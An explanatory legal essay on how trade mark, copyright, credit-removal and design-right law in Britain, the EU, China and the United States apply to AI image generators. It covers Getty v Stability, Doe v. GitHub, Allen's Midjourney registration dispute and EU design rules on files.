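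British law gave Getty three ways to complain about this. A business infringes a registered trade mark if it uses:

1. an identical sign for identical goods or services;
2. an identical or similar sign for identical or similar goods or services, in a way likely to confuse the public;
3. a sign that takes unfair advantage of a well-known mark or damages it.

In November 2025 the High Court of Justice found limited infringement on the first two grounds, and Getty lost on the third. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*, confusion was likely over some iStock watermarks from version 1 models and some Getty Images watermarks from version 2 models. *Pixels at Dawn* (2025), a note by the law firm Orrick, says the findings also depended on how users had accessed the model.

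Mrs Justice Joanna Smith called her findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope". She could not determine that the infringements were widespread or that they continued after version 2 (Tobitt, 2025, *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'*). Law360's *Getty Gets Pyrrhic Victory In UK Stability AI Case* reports that there was no evidence of a British user generating one of the watermarks, and that the judge thought it "impossible" to know how many infringing ones people had made. She inferred that, on balance, at least one user of certain early versions would have generated one.

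On 16 December 2025 Smith refused Stability permission to appeal against that inference and the finding of confusion. Stability had argued that a watermark makes a picture unusable, so people would discard it, and that it would be illogical to read the watermark as a statement of who made the picture. The argument has some force, since the user has just watched the program make the picture. But Smith thought it relied on too much analysis by the average consumer and lacked evidence.

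The trade mark ruling may be more useful to creators on who is responsible for an output. In a statement that Tobitt quotes, Getty said the court had rejected Stability's attempt to blame the user, because the model's provider controls the training pictures. The American character cases have not yet settled whether the user or the company makes an output. The question is easier when the output carries a watermark, because few people who ask for a picture want another company's watermark on it.

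Getty gained little from a long trial. Stability gave the court a voluntary undertaking about its future conduct, but it had already retired the models concerned. The judge also found no basis for additional damages.

An illustrator could register her name or signature as a British trade mark and rely on the same grounds. A general model is unlikely to reproduce her signature, but a model that a competitor fine-tunes on her drawings might. If she signs every drawing in the same corner, that model may learn to put something like her signature there, and the competitor might sell the images without noticing it.

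Without a registration she would have to rely on passing off, which protects a trader's goodwill against misrepresentations that damage it. A small business can have goodwill, but she would need customers who recognise her name. Getty also claimed passing off, but the judge did not decide the claim. Lewis Silkin's *A mark of progress* (2025) doubts that Getty could have proved even the modest damage required, because its claim of harm to a well-known mark had failed. The illustrator might have a better chance of proving damage if a client could testify that he bought someone else's picture because he thought it was hers.

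### Getty's American lawsuit

Getty is suing in the United States over the same watermarks and the copying of its photographs. It sued in Delaware in February 2023, then withdrew the case in August 2025 and refiled it in California, where Stability accepted the court's jurisdiction. Stability asked the new court to dismiss six of Getty's seven claims. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (Thompson, 2026) dismissed one of the six on 23 April 2026 and let the other five proceed.

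Stability did not challenge Getty's copyright infringement claim, so Judge Trina Thompson had no reason to rule on it, and her order doesn't show how she views training or fair use. Bloomberg Law's *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal* (2026), which puts the number of photographs at more than 12 million, mistakenly says that she found this claim sufficient too.

Thompson rejected Getty's claim over false copyright information but gave it until 7 May to amend the claim. American law prohibits attaching a false credit to a work only if the defendant knows that the credit is false and intends it to enable or conceal infringement. Thompson accepted that Getty had adequately alleged knowledge but found no allegation of intent, partly because Getty itself had described the distorted watermarks as a by-product of memorisation. The claim would be difficult to fix because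 a Getty watermark on a generated picture tends to expose the copying of Getty's photographs.

The trade mark infringement claim survived because Thompson thought the distorted watermark might somewhat confuse people about where a picture came from. Getty had cited examples that users reported, and had alleged that generated pictures compete with its own. Judges rarely dismiss such claims before seeing evidence, because confusion depends heavily on the facts.

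Stability argued that the next claim, for false designation of origin, was actually a copyright claim. It relied on *Dastar* (2003), in which the Supreme Court held that a company had not violated trade mark law by copying an old television series and selling it as its own. Thompson found Getty's claim different because Getty was complaining that Stability had put Getty's name on pictures Getty didn't make. An illustrator may therefore be able to use trade mark law when her name appears on somebody else's work, although *Dastar* makes it hard to do so when a company leaves her name off her own.

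Getty's federal and California claims for trade mark dilution also survived. Dilution law protects only very famous marks against uses that weaken them, so an illustrator who isn't famous has no dilution claim. Getty had to allege that its name is a "household name", and it cited 2.8 billion searches a year on its website, more than 708,000 customers and eight registered marks. That was enough for now, but those customers are mostly businesses that buy pictures, and Getty may struggle to prove that the general public knows its name as well as they do.

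The last claim, under California's unfair competition law, proceeded because Getty alleged that its clients were likely to think Stability was affiliated with Getty. Getty still has to prove all these trade mark and competition claims, whereas the British court reached its narrower findings after a trial.

LexBlog's *Northern District of California Allows Trademark Claims Against AI to Proceed* (2026) suggests that a trade mark owner may have a stronger case if a company knows its outputs reproduce the mark and does nothing about it. An illustrator who finds her signature on generated pictures should therefore report it to the company and keep a record of the reply.

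### The rule against removing credits

An artist whose name a generator leaves out can try suing under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The Act calls a work's credits "copyright management information", which includes the title, the author's and copyright owner's names, and the terms of use (Sookman, *Generative AI litigation*, 2024). Section 1202(b) prohibits intentionally removing or altering that information without permission, and distributing works while knowing that someone has removed it. Under the text quoted by Venable (2024), the defendant must also have known, or had reasonable grounds to know, that this would enable or conceal copyright infringement.

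Claimants like this rule because a court can award between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation without proof of loss. The rule could also help the many illustrators who never registered their copyright, because courts generally don't require the timely registration needed for statutory damages for infringement. If a company had unlawfully removed the credit from each of the illustrator's 300 drawings, and a court counted each removal as one violation, she would be owed at least $750,000.

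Removal is difficult to prove. One theory is that the model removes the credit when it produces a picture without it. The *Andersen* artists argued this, but Judge Orrick dismissed their claim in August 2024 without leave to amend. He thought the rule covered only identical copies, and the generated pictures were not identical to the training pictures. Other trial judges disagreed about whether copies must be identical. The News/Media Alliance, which represents publishers, urged the Ninth Circuit to reject that requirement in *Doe v. GitHub*, a case about computer code.

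The programmers in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* had published code on GitHub under licences that often required anyone copying it to credit them. They sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot, a tool trained on their code, because it could produce "essentially verbatim" copies without the credits. On 16 September 2026 the appeals court ruled against them. Miller (2026) reasoned that Copilot creates new works that never had credits, rather than removing credits from existing copies.

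CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), a technology trade group's brief supporting GitHub, quotes the court's rule that a claimant must allege removal "from copies of existing protected works". The claim therefore depends on whether someone removed a credit from such a copy, rather than on how closely the output matches the original. The brief acknowledges that strong similarity can be circumstantial evidence of removal. But a missing credit on a similar work is not enough by itself.

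The ruling rejects a broader reading of the statute. Six months earlier, Bersh (2026) had described section 1202 as requiring anyone who copies a work to copy its credits with it, in a *Stanford Law Review* note titled *Beyond Infringement*. Mullin (2026) welcomed the court's refusal to turn a narrow provision into a new source of liability, in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, written for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation. The statute's wording supports the court, since leaving a name off is not the same as removing it. But it is odd to call an "essentially verbatim" copy a new work. The second user's near copy of the illustrator's drawing could lack her signature without breaking this rule, although she could still sue over the copying.

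The other theory is that the developer removes credits while preparing its training data, for example by cropping out signatures or deleting the author's name from image files. The Ninth Circuit refused to consider this in *GitHub* because the programmers had forfeited the argument, so the question remains open. This theory fits the statute's wording better, because the developer starts with an existing, credited copy. An illustrator would need evidence of what the developer's software did, and downloading a signed drawing does not remove the signature. If the software dropped the author's name when it shrank a file, the removal may also have been unintentional.

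Even proof that a developer deliberately removed copyright information may not be enough to win a claim. Authors who sued Meta over its Llama models also accused it of stripping this information from their books. Chhabria (2025) found the training fair and rejected the removal claim, reasoning that Meta could not have intended to assist infringement by doing something it correctly thought was fair use. A developer that wins on fair use will therefore usually defeat this claim too.

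Visual artists have had no more success so far. Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reports that a California judge dismissed a proposed class action by a Los Angeles artist who says Meta removed such information from art used to train AI, but allowed the artist to amend the complaint. The most useful evidence for an illustrator in the same position would be a developer's copy of a drawing with the signature cropped out. She is unlikely to see that copy unless her case survives long enough for a court to order the developer to produce its files.

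## Whether anyone owns an AI-generated image

If nobody owns the copyright in a generated picture, other people can copy it freely, which makes it less valuable to some buyers. A publisher that put a generated picture of a fox on a novel couldn't use copyright to stop a rival from printing the same picture on lunchboxes. This gives the publisher a reason to hire an illustrator, who can sell it an exclusive right. A café that needs a fox for this week's menu doesn't care who copies the menu, so illustrators can still lose that kind of work to generated pictures.

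A user's lack of copyright in an image doesn't affect anyone else's rights. A near copy of an illustrator's drawing still contains her expression, so strangers can't copy it freely. A generator's terms of service may say that users own their outputs, but that contract applies only between the user and the company and can't create a copyright that binds everyone else.

### Human authorship in the United States

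Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" with the U.S. Copyright Office. He named his program, the Creativity Machine, as the picture's author and said the program had made it on its own. The Office refused. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the refusal on 18 March 2025, according to The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works*.

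The statute doesn't define "author", but the court found that many of its provisions make sense only if authors are human. For example, copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to a widow, widower or children. On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*), which leaves the ruling in place but doesn't endorse it. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) points out that the justices could still take up human authorship in a later case.

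*Thaler v. Perlmutter* left open how much a person must contribute to be the author of an AI-generated image, because Thaler had told the Copyright Office that he played no part in making the picture. The judges said that someone who uses AI can be the author of the result. Nearly every user contributes something, even if only a typed sentence, so most disputes will be about whether that contribution was enough.

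The Office had already faced that question over *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book by Kristina Kashtanova. It registered the book, then learned that Kashtanova had made the pictures with Midjourney, using "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts". In February 2023 it replaced the registration with a narrower one. Kashtanova kept the copyright in the text and in how they had selected the pictures and arranged them with the words, but not in the pictures themselves. Reprinting a whole page could therefore infringe, but copying one generated picture from it probably would not.

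### Allen's 624 prompts

Jason Allen's picture "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial" won the digital art prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. His application to register it didn't mention AI, and the Copyright Office learned from news coverage that he had used Midjourney. Enforcing the rule on human authorship depends partly on applicants being honest, because an examiner can't always tell how someone made a picture.

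The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the government's account of what Allen did. He entered prompts at least 624 times, and Midjourney returned four pictures each time. He chose one, asked for variations on it and picked the version he liked best. He then corrected flaws in Photoshop and enlarged the picture with other software. He would not show the Office his prompts and said that doing so would be like explaining a magic trick.

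The examiner accepted that Allen had added creative work and offered to consider registering that part if he disclaimed the rest. Allen wanted to register the whole picture. The Office refused, and he sued in September 2024.

The second part of the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025) concludes that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone don't give a user enough control to be the author. It compares the user to a client who commissions a painting. The client may describe the picture in detail and reject several attempts, but the painter still decides how to carry out the description.

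Two older cases illustrate when the Office considers someone who directs others' work to be an author. In one, a woman told programmers what her company's software should do, and a court held that this did not make her an author. In the other, a man assembled a set of maps and gave a printer instructions so specific that the printer only had to follow them mechanically. He could be the author without having printed anything. The Office thinks an image generator is more like the programmers than the printer, because it makes creative choices that the user hasn't made.

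To demonstrate this, the Office asked Google's Gemini for an image of a cat wearing glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt said nothing about the cat's breed, colour or expression, so the program supplied them. It also gave the cat a human hand to hold the newspaper. When the Office entered the same prompt again, it got a very different cat.

Allen's effort doesn't help him under this approach, because hard work doesn't count towards copyright under *Feist*. The Office describes repeated prompting as "re-rolling" the dice, which gives the user more pictures to choose from but no more control over any of them. A commentary in the National Law Review objects that many artists work this way, turning small accidents into parts of the finished picture. The Office had considered Jackson Pollock, who could not predict exactly where his paint would land. It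 answered that he still chose the colours, the layers and where to put each addition, and made the movements himself.

Allen also compares himself to a photographer. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art*, he argues that the Office applies a double standard, because photographers get copyright even when chance plays a part in the result. The comparison has some force, since somebody who points a phone at a sunset may make fewer choices than Allen did and usually still gets a copyright. But that copyright covers only what the photographer contributed, such as the angle and timing, not the sunset. If a court treated Allen the same way, it would still have to identify which visible parts of the picture came from him, which is hard to do without seeing his prompts.

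The government argues in its brief that there is no sign Allen's first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the 624th, so he could only accept or reject each picture as a whole. But it acknowledges that the case does not concern models released since early 2025, which let people revise a picture by asking for changes in plain English. For example, a user can now keep the fox and the street in a picture and ask only for a yellow coat. The program still determines how the coat folds, but the user has more control over which parts stay and which change. A ruling on the 2022 version of Midjourney might therefore have little bearing on the generators people use today.

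Both sides have asked Judge William Martínez to decide the case without a trial. The law firm McBrayer expected him to rule in the second or third quarter of 2026. The case was still pending when Romano Law published *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* on 7 July 2026, and no ruling appears to have been reported since. Frankfurt Kurnit expects the ruling to be the first court decision to directly address how much human direction is enough for copyright.

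The judge could avoid at least part of the question. The government argues that if the picture contains more than a trivial amount of material Allen didn't create, the Copyright Office was entitled to require a disclaimer. It also says that even if Allen wins, the judge can only send his application back to be reconsidered, not order the Office to register the picture.

### What editing and arrangement add

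Despite its refusals, the Office does register works that contain AI-generated material. In January 2025 it said it had registered hundreds of them, and a year later it told the court in Allen's case that the number was in the thousands. A film with generated backgrounds is still protected as a whole, although the backgrounds may not be protected separately.

A person can add authorship by creatively choosing and arranging generated pictures, as Kashtanova did, or by changing them. Combining two or three pictures usually isn't enough. The Office also thinks tools for regenerating a selected part of a picture can give the user more control than prompts do, because the user decides where each element goes. It registered "A Single Piece of American Cheese" on this basis in January 2025. Its maker had repeatedly marked areas of a generated image and replaced their contents. The registration covers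 how he selected and arranged the generated pieces, but not the pieces themselves.

Commercial users can easily get some protection for AI-generated images. A publisher, for example, can ask a designer to rework a generated cover and then claim copyright in the designer's changes. Rivals may leave the whole cover alone because they can't tell which parts are free to copy. The publisher would then get much of the exclusivity it would have paid an illustrator for.

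### *Li v. Liu* and later Chinese cases

The Beijing Internet Court reached a different result in *Li v. Liu* in November 2023. Li had used Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman and posted it online. Liu used it without permission to illustrate a poem on a blog. The court held that Li was the author and awarded him 500 yuan, about $70.

Like the American courts, the Beijing judges required a human author, but they saw much more authorship in the prompts. Li had entered more than 150 prompt terms, many of them naming things to leave out, and had adjusted the prompts and settings after seeing the results. The court thought these choices reflected his personal judgment and made the picture an "intellectual achievement". The Copyright Office would probably treat the same choices as mere instructions. Li's case for authorship is not obviously better than Allen's, since Allen also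 revised his prompts after seeing what they produced.

Later Chinese courts have asked for more evidence. In a case reported in 2025, a designer had used Midjourney to make pictures of a transparent children's chair shaped like a butterfly, and sued a company that sold similar chairs. A court in Zhangjiagang, near Shanghai, rejected her copyright claim because she had no original records of how she made the pictures and could not reproduce them for the court. The Beijing Internet Court refused a claim over a picture of a cat pendant because the claimant offered only a later recreation of the process as evidence.

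These refusals are compatible with *Li v. Liu*, because they concern proof more than principle. But they make the Chinese rule much less generous in practice, as few people save every prompt and draft. The requirement to reproduce a picture seems too strict. Most painters couldn't repeat a watercolour exactly. A generator can also return a nearly identical picture if the user has saved the random starting number, even if they had no idea what that number would produce.

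A Shanghai court has also refused to protect prompts. According to the National Law Review's *Shanghai Huangpu District People's Court* (2026), the claimant had written six sets of prompts for jellyfish, butterflies and other subjects in the style of the Art Nouveau artist Alphonse Mucha. The court ruled only on the prompts as text, not on who owns the pictures. The ruling is still in some tension with *Li v. Liu*, because if a prompt contains no protected expression, it is harder to explain how typing one makes somebody the author of a picture.

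### Computer-generated works in Britain

In Britain, the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 protects computer-generated works, which it defines as those a computer generates "in circumstances such that there is no human author". The law treats the person who made the "arrangements necessary" for creating the work as its author. Protection lasts 50 years from the end of the year in which the work was made, shorter than the usual term.

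Parliament wrote this rule long before image generators existed, and it isn't clear whether the necessary arrangements for a generated picture are made by the user who asks for it or the developer who built and trained the program. In 2006 the High Court held that a computer game's programmer had made the arrangements for the images displayed during play, and that the player had contributed nothing artistic. An image generator's user has a better claim than that player, because she asks for a particular picture and the developer doesn't know what she will want.

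A more basic problem with the provision is that an artistic work must be original, and British courts now ask whether a work reflects its author's own free and creative choices. A work with no human author can hardly pass that test. Courts could apply a lower standard to computer-generated works, but the Act doesn't set one.

In March 2026 the British government proposed removing this protection, but it stays in force until Parliament passes legislation to remove it. The change would not affect pictures that human authors make using AI as a tool, because ordinary copyright already covers them.

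The case for keeping the protection, that it encourages people to invest in making new works, is weak for pictures that take seconds to generate. Removing the protection would also stop the illustrator's competitors from claiming rights in their generated pictures that she might infringe by drawing something similar. That risk could grow as more pictures are generated, although she would infringe only if she had copied one.

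### Four ways to make a fox

Suppose a competitor types one prompt, "fox in a raincoat, rainy street, ink", and uses the first result. He has no copyright in the United States, and probably none in China. In Britain, for now, he could claim the picture as a computer-generated work if he can show that it is original. The illustrator could therefore copy his fox freely in the United States, but would risk infringing copyright in Britain.

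The US Copyright Office does not recognize a user as the author of an AI-generated image even if they entered hundreds of prompts before choosing it, and *Allen v. Perlmutter* may show whether a court agrees. The user would have a stronger claim if they used a recent generator to change one part of the picture at a time, especially if they marked the areas themselves. In China, they have a reasonable claim if they kept their prompts and drafts. A British court might accept them as the human author, which would give them a longer copyright term than the one for computer-generated works.

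The position is different when someone starts from their own sketch, because they already have a copyright in it. Kashtanova also made "Rose Enigma", which the Office's report describes, by drawing a mask-like face with roses and asking a generator to make it realistic. The Office registered the parts of the drawing that were still clearly visible, such as the outline of the mask and the arrangement of the stems, but excluded the lighting and the realistic nose and lips, which the generator added. The Office had refused another applicant who gave an AI program his own photograph and asked for it in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, partly because the photograph wasn't clearly recognisable in the result.

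An illustrator who uploads her ink drawing of a fox to an image generator and asks it only to add colour should keep her rights in the fox's pose and outline. If the generator redraws the fox completely, she may have no new rights to claim in the result. A competitor who uploads her drawing gets no rights in her fox and may infringe her copyright by doing so.

Someone who repaints an AI-generated image by hand owns the copyright in what she adds, provided it is creative enough. If she generates a street, paints her own fox into it and changes the light, she owns the fox and her changes to the street. Removing a few stray marks is not creative enough. Neither is copying the whole output faithfully in oils, however long it takes, because that adds no expression of her own. She has a reason not to publish the original output, because anyone who has it can use the generated street without touching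 what she painted, while a rival who has only the finished picture must work out which parts are hers.

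## Design rights and AI-generated designs

Image generators can draw products such as chairs and coats, and a factory can then make them. Copyright protects the shape of useful objects only in part, so a maker whose product is imitated usually has to rely on design rights. These differ from copyright in two ways that matter for AI. Some can be infringed without copying, and in Europe a design can qualify for protection without any creative effort.

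### What each right covers

*European Union designs (codification)* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), the EU statute now in force, defines a design as the appearance of all or part of a product, including its lines, shape, colours, texture and decoration. The design must be new and have "individual character", meaning that its overall impression on an informed user differs from that of every earlier design. The informed user is an imaginary customer who knows the products in that sector and looks at them closely, but isn't a designer. A rival product infringes if it doesn't make a different overall impression on this user. Where technical function dictates most of a product's shape, small differences can be enough to create a different impression.

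Britain kept these rights in its own law when it left the EU. It also has an older unregistered right, which Parliament created in 1988 for functional products such as car parts. The United States has only the design patent and no automatic right.

| Right | What it protects | How long it lasts | Must the owner prove copying? | Test for infringement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU registered design | Appearance of all or part of a product | Up to 25 years from filing, renewed every five | No, except while publication is deferred | Overall impression |
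| EU unregistered design | The same | 3 years from first disclosure in the EU | Yes | Overall impression |
| UK registered design | The same | Up to 25 years, renewed every five | No | Overall impression |
| UK supplementary unregistered design | The same | 3 years from disclosure in the UK | Yes | Overall impression |
| UK unregistered design right | Shape and configuration, inside or out, but not surface decoration | 10 years from first marketing or 15 from first recording, whichever is shorter | Yes | Whether the article matches the design exactly or substantially |
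| US design patent | Ornamental design of a manufactured article | 15 years from grant | No | Ordinary observer |

The American test for design patent infringement comes from *Gorham v. White*, an 1871 Supreme Court case about silver cutlery. Two designs are substantially the same if the resemblance would deceive an ordinary buyer into purchasing one in place of the other. Since 2008, courts have assumed that this buyer also knows the earlier designs.

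Registration matters more when companies use image generators. If a furniture company sells a chair based on a generated picture, and the chair makes the same overall impression as a registered design, the company infringes in the EU and Britain. This is true even if nobody at the company had seen the registered design and the model had never processed a picture of it. A seller can also infringe a design patent without knowing about the patented design. The company can search the registers before selling the chair, but shapes are harder to search for than names.

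The illustrator could use this system too, because the EU's definition of a product includes graphic works and surface patterns. If she registered her fox drawing as a design, she could act against a lookalike even if somebody had made it independently. But she has to apply within 12 months of first publishing a drawing, so it is too late for any that has been on her website longer than that.

### Whether training uses a protected design

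A developer that downloads photographs of a chair copies the photographs, which raises a copyright question. It is less clear that the developer "uses" the design of the chair, because training a model does not make a chair. The EU regulation's list of uses includes making, offering, selling, importing and stocking products. Britain's list for registered designs is similar, and American patent law forbids making, using, selling, offering to sell or importing the patented article.

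An owner could answer that the EU list contains only examples. The regulation also has an exception for reproducing a design to cite it or to teach, which would have little purpose if showing a design in a picture never counted as use. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice applied that exception to BigBen, which sold accessories for Nintendo's consoles and showed the consoles in its advertising. The court held that the pictures could be lawful citations, subject to conditions. If an advertiser needs an exception for a picture, perhaps a developer does too. Design law has no equivalent of the text and data mining exception, so the developer would have to rely on a narrower exception for its training, such as the one for experimental purposes.

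This argument probably goes too far. BigBen showed its pictures to customers to sell goods, whereas training copies stay in storage. Design offices also publish pictures of registered designs so that competitors can see what to avoid. In 2024, EU legislators wrote a specific rule for digital files used to make products, which they would hardly have needed if every copy of a picture already counted as use. No court appears to have decided whether training on pictures of products infringes a design right.

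### The EU's rule on files

The rule comes from the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2822* (2024), which changed EU design law from 1 May 2025. A consolidated text, Regulation 2026/715, replaced the amended law on 1 July 2026, but Global Law Experts says this did not change the substance. National design laws will follow more slowly, since Lexis+ reports that member states have until 9 December 2027 to implement the accompanying directive.

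Under the rule, a design owner can stop others from creating, downloading, copying or sharing "any medium or software which records the design" to enable someone to make the product. Owners of unregistered designs can also use the rule if they prove copying. Legislators were thinking of 3D printing, which, according to the preamble, is spreading through industry "including with the help of artificial intelligence". The IPKat's *Design reform reaches its finale* (2024) says that home 3D printing looked like the next big challenge when work on the reform began, but has not taken off.

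"Any medium or software" is broad enough to include a file of model weights. But the weights must also record the design, and a model that has learned only what chairs generally look like doesn't record any particular chair. If the model had memorised one, the design's owner could rely on the Munich court's reasoning about song lyrics. The record might still be partial, because a model trained only on front views of a chair may not be able to reproduce its back accurately.

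The requirement of purpose is a bigger obstacle. A company that releases a general image generator intends it for making pictures, even if a few users may later make chairs. The wording also leaves some doubt about whether the purpose that counts is the downloader's or the one for which the file was originally recorded. A factory that saves an ordinary shop photograph in order to copy the chair infringes on the first reading but not on the second, because the shop took the photograph to sell chairs. The preamble has the same ambiguity. The first reading seems more sensible, since it catches the person preparing to copy but not a customer who saves the same photograph to compare prices.

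A general model is therefore very unlikely to break the rule. A company would have a better case against somebody who fine-tuned a model on its registered chairs and sold the model to factories as a way to reproduce them. Some generators also turn a photograph into a file for 3D printing. A user who does this with a photograph of a protected lamp, in order to manufacture the lamp, creates exactly the kind of file the legislators had in mind. No court appears to have applied the rule to a model or its output yet.

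British law has had a similar rule since 1988, but it applies only to the older unregistered design right and not to registered designs. The owner of that right has the exclusive right to make a "design document" for commercial purposes if the document is meant to enable someone to make the article. Design documents include photographs and computer data. A manufacturer could therefore infringe by generating a picture that copies the shape of a protected kettle for its factory to work from.

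### Pictures of products that nobody has made

The owner of a design may be able to act against a copy shown in an AI-generated picture before anyone makes the product. For example, a shop might list generated pictures of chairs and order the chairs only after customers have paid. In the EU and Britain, offering a product that uses a protected design is itself an infringement, as is offering to sell a patented article in the United States. In 2010 an American appeals court accepted that a contract for an oil rig could infringe a patent even though the rig was unfinished. That case concerned a technical invention, but the same provision governs design patents.

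Without an offer or a plan to manufacture, the law is less clear. The EU's 2024 reform made clear that a product can exist in "a non-physical form", so a chair that players can buy in a video game could qualify. EU protection also isn't limited to the kind of product named in the application, so the owner of a registered design for a wooden chair could argue that the digital one infringes it. An American court rejected a comparable claim in 2014, when the owner of a design patent for a stun gun sued the publisher of a *Call of Duty* game that included a similar weapon. The court found that no ordinary observer would have bought the game thinking it was a stun gun.

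A picture that shows a chair is further from being a product, but some European judges have treated pictures as capable of infringing a design right. In January 2011 a Dutch court, without hearing the artist Nadia Plesner's side, ordered her to stop showing a painting in which a starving child holds a bag with Louis Vuitton's registered pattern. The court lifted the order that May because her freedom of expression outweighed the company's rights. It would not have needed to weigh the two if a painting could never infringe.

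The EU statute now has an exception for comment, critique and parody, and it also exempts private, non-commercial acts. Someone who generates pictures of a designer lamp to plan their own living room is therefore probably not infringing. An advertising agency that puts the same lamp in a campaign for a rival lamp maker would find it harder to rely on either exception.

Flat designs raise fewer of these difficulties. If the illustrator had registered her fox as a graphic work, a near copy would itself be a product bearing the design, whether or not the user printed it on bags.

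### Proving copying through a model

Anyone suing over an unregistered design right must prove copying, usually by showing access and similarity, as in copyright. A defendant who used a generator can say, perhaps truthfully, that she had never seen the claimant's design.

Under the EU regulation, a use does not result from copying if it comes from "an independent work of creation" by a designer who was probably not familiar with the earlier design. The defendant can argue that she is the designer and did not know of the original, but the work must also be independent. If the model learned the shape from photographs of the claimant's chair and reproduced it, the result depended on that chair, whatever she knew. As the designer, she would have to explain where the shape came from. She can hardly avoid this by saying that the machine designed the chair, because the exception is for a designer's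 own creation.

Under the regulation, infringement depends on whether the use "results from copying", not on whether the user knew about the copying. That wording favours the claimant. If knowledge were required, a company could avoid unregistered rights altogether by using a machine to analyse its competitors' products. British law is clearer for the older unregistered right, since reproduction may be indirect under the 1988 Act. Someone who copies a copy therefore infringes, and a model trained on photographs could be the intermediate step. The Act's only requirement for how much of the shape must survive that step is that the final article match the design exactly or substantially.

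Proof will often fail before a court reaches these questions. Showing that the model learned from a few thousand chairs, including the claimant's, doesn't show that this one came from hers. She would want:

- photographs of her chair in the training data, or on a public list such as LAION's;
- arbitrary details that reappear, such as an odd number of slats or a misplaced screw;
- the kind of prompt tests that can show a model has memorised a drawing.

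If the user uploaded a photograph of the chair, the prompt history may prove copying without any of this.

Unregistered EU design protection lasts only three years, and it may expire before customers use a model trained on the design, because developers collect training data months or years earlier. If the claimant first showed the design after the developer had stopped collecting pictures, the model cannot have learned it in training. The developer would lose this defence if the generator searches the web while answering prompts.

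In *Gautzsch* (2014), a dispute between two garden furniture companies over a pavilion, the EU's Court of Justice held that the owner of the design must prove copying. It also held that national judges must use whatever procedural rules they have to ease this burden if it would make proof impossible or excessively difficult. The owner of a chair design could use the ruling to ask for the AI developer's training records, or for an order that the defendant explain how it arrived at its design. But the developer may not be a party to the case, and a small furniture company may have no records of its own. No court appears to have ruled on copying through an AI model under any of these unregistered rights.

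### Who owns a generated design

EU design law requires much less of a designer than copyright requires of an author. In *Deity Shoes v Mundorama Confort* (2025), a Spanish company claimed rights in shoes assembled from Chinese suppliers' catalogues. The company had mostly chosen among the colours, materials, buckles and laces on offer, which its rivals said wasn't designing.

The Court of Justice held on 18 December 2025 that the owner of a design does not have to show a minimum degree of creation. The design must be new and have individual character, and it can meet both conditions even if all its parts came from a catalogue. The word "designer" in the statute matters only for deciding who gets the right. The court also held that fashion trends don't restrict a designer's freedom in the way that technical function does, so a company can't justify small differences from earlier designs by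 pointing to current trends. It left the court in Alicante to decide whether the shoes in this case differed enough from earlier ones.

The judgment doesn't mention AI, and it applied the law as it stood before the 2024 reform, which left the two conditions unchanged. Its reasoning still helps people who use generators, because someone who types a prompt, looks through 50 generated shoes and picks one has done roughly as much as someone who picks a sole and a buckle from a list. Individual character may be the harder condition to meet, because a generator prompted for "a fashionable ankle boot" tends to return something close to existing boots.

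The EU regulation gives the right to a design to "the designer" but doesn't specify who that is when no human designed it. For registered designs, this gap may have little practical effect. The law presumes that the registered holder is entitled to the design, and only the person who is really entitled to it can have the registration cancelled on that ground. If there is no such person, nobody can bring the challenge. The presumption doesn't cover unregistered designs, so a claimant would have to show that she, or someone whose rights she acquired, designed the product.

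A picture with no American copyright might become a registered EU design, with up to 25 years' protection. The EU office doesn't check whether a design is new before registering it. If a user registers a near copy of an illustrator's picture of a fox, the illustrator has some defence, because a copyright owner can have a design declared invalid if it uses her work without permission.

American law is stricter. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court held that only a human can be an inventor. Stephen Thaler had sought patents on technical inventions with his AI system named as the inventor, but design patents also need an inventor. Guidance issued by the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office in November 2025 treats AI as a tool and asks whether a person conceived the invention, and the Office applies the same approach to designs. Conception means having a definite idea of the finished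 thing. A designer who sketches a lamp and asks a generator to render it has such an idea, but a user who asks for "an interesting lamp" and likes the fourth result probably does not.

British law expressly protects computer-generated designs, but inconsistently. Registered designs and the older unregistered right follow the copyright rule, so the designer is whoever made the arrangements necessary to create the design. Supplementary unregistered designs have no such rule. The older right also requires originality, which causes the same difficulty as in copyright, even when British judges look for time, labour and skill instead of creative choices.

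### Publishing designs in bulk

A company could make it harder for human designers to protect their work by publishing AI-generated designs, even if it doesn't own them. Under EU law, a design is new only if nobody has already made an identical one public, and designs count as identical if they differ only in "immaterial details". The regulation doesn't require that a person made the earlier design or that anyone manufactured it.

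If a chair has ten features and each comes in six versions, there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible chairs. A company generating a million pictures a day could publish them all in two months. Real chairs vary in more ways, but the pictures wouldn't need to match a later chair exactly to block it. Under EU law, a chair that makes the same overall impression as one of the pictures lacks individual character. The new chair is compared with each earlier design separately, so an opponent can't combine the legs from one picture with the back from another. American law is stricter, because a design patent must also not be obvious. An examiner can combine earlier designs in some circumstances to show that a design is obvious, and a 2024 appeals court decision made the test for doing so more flexible.

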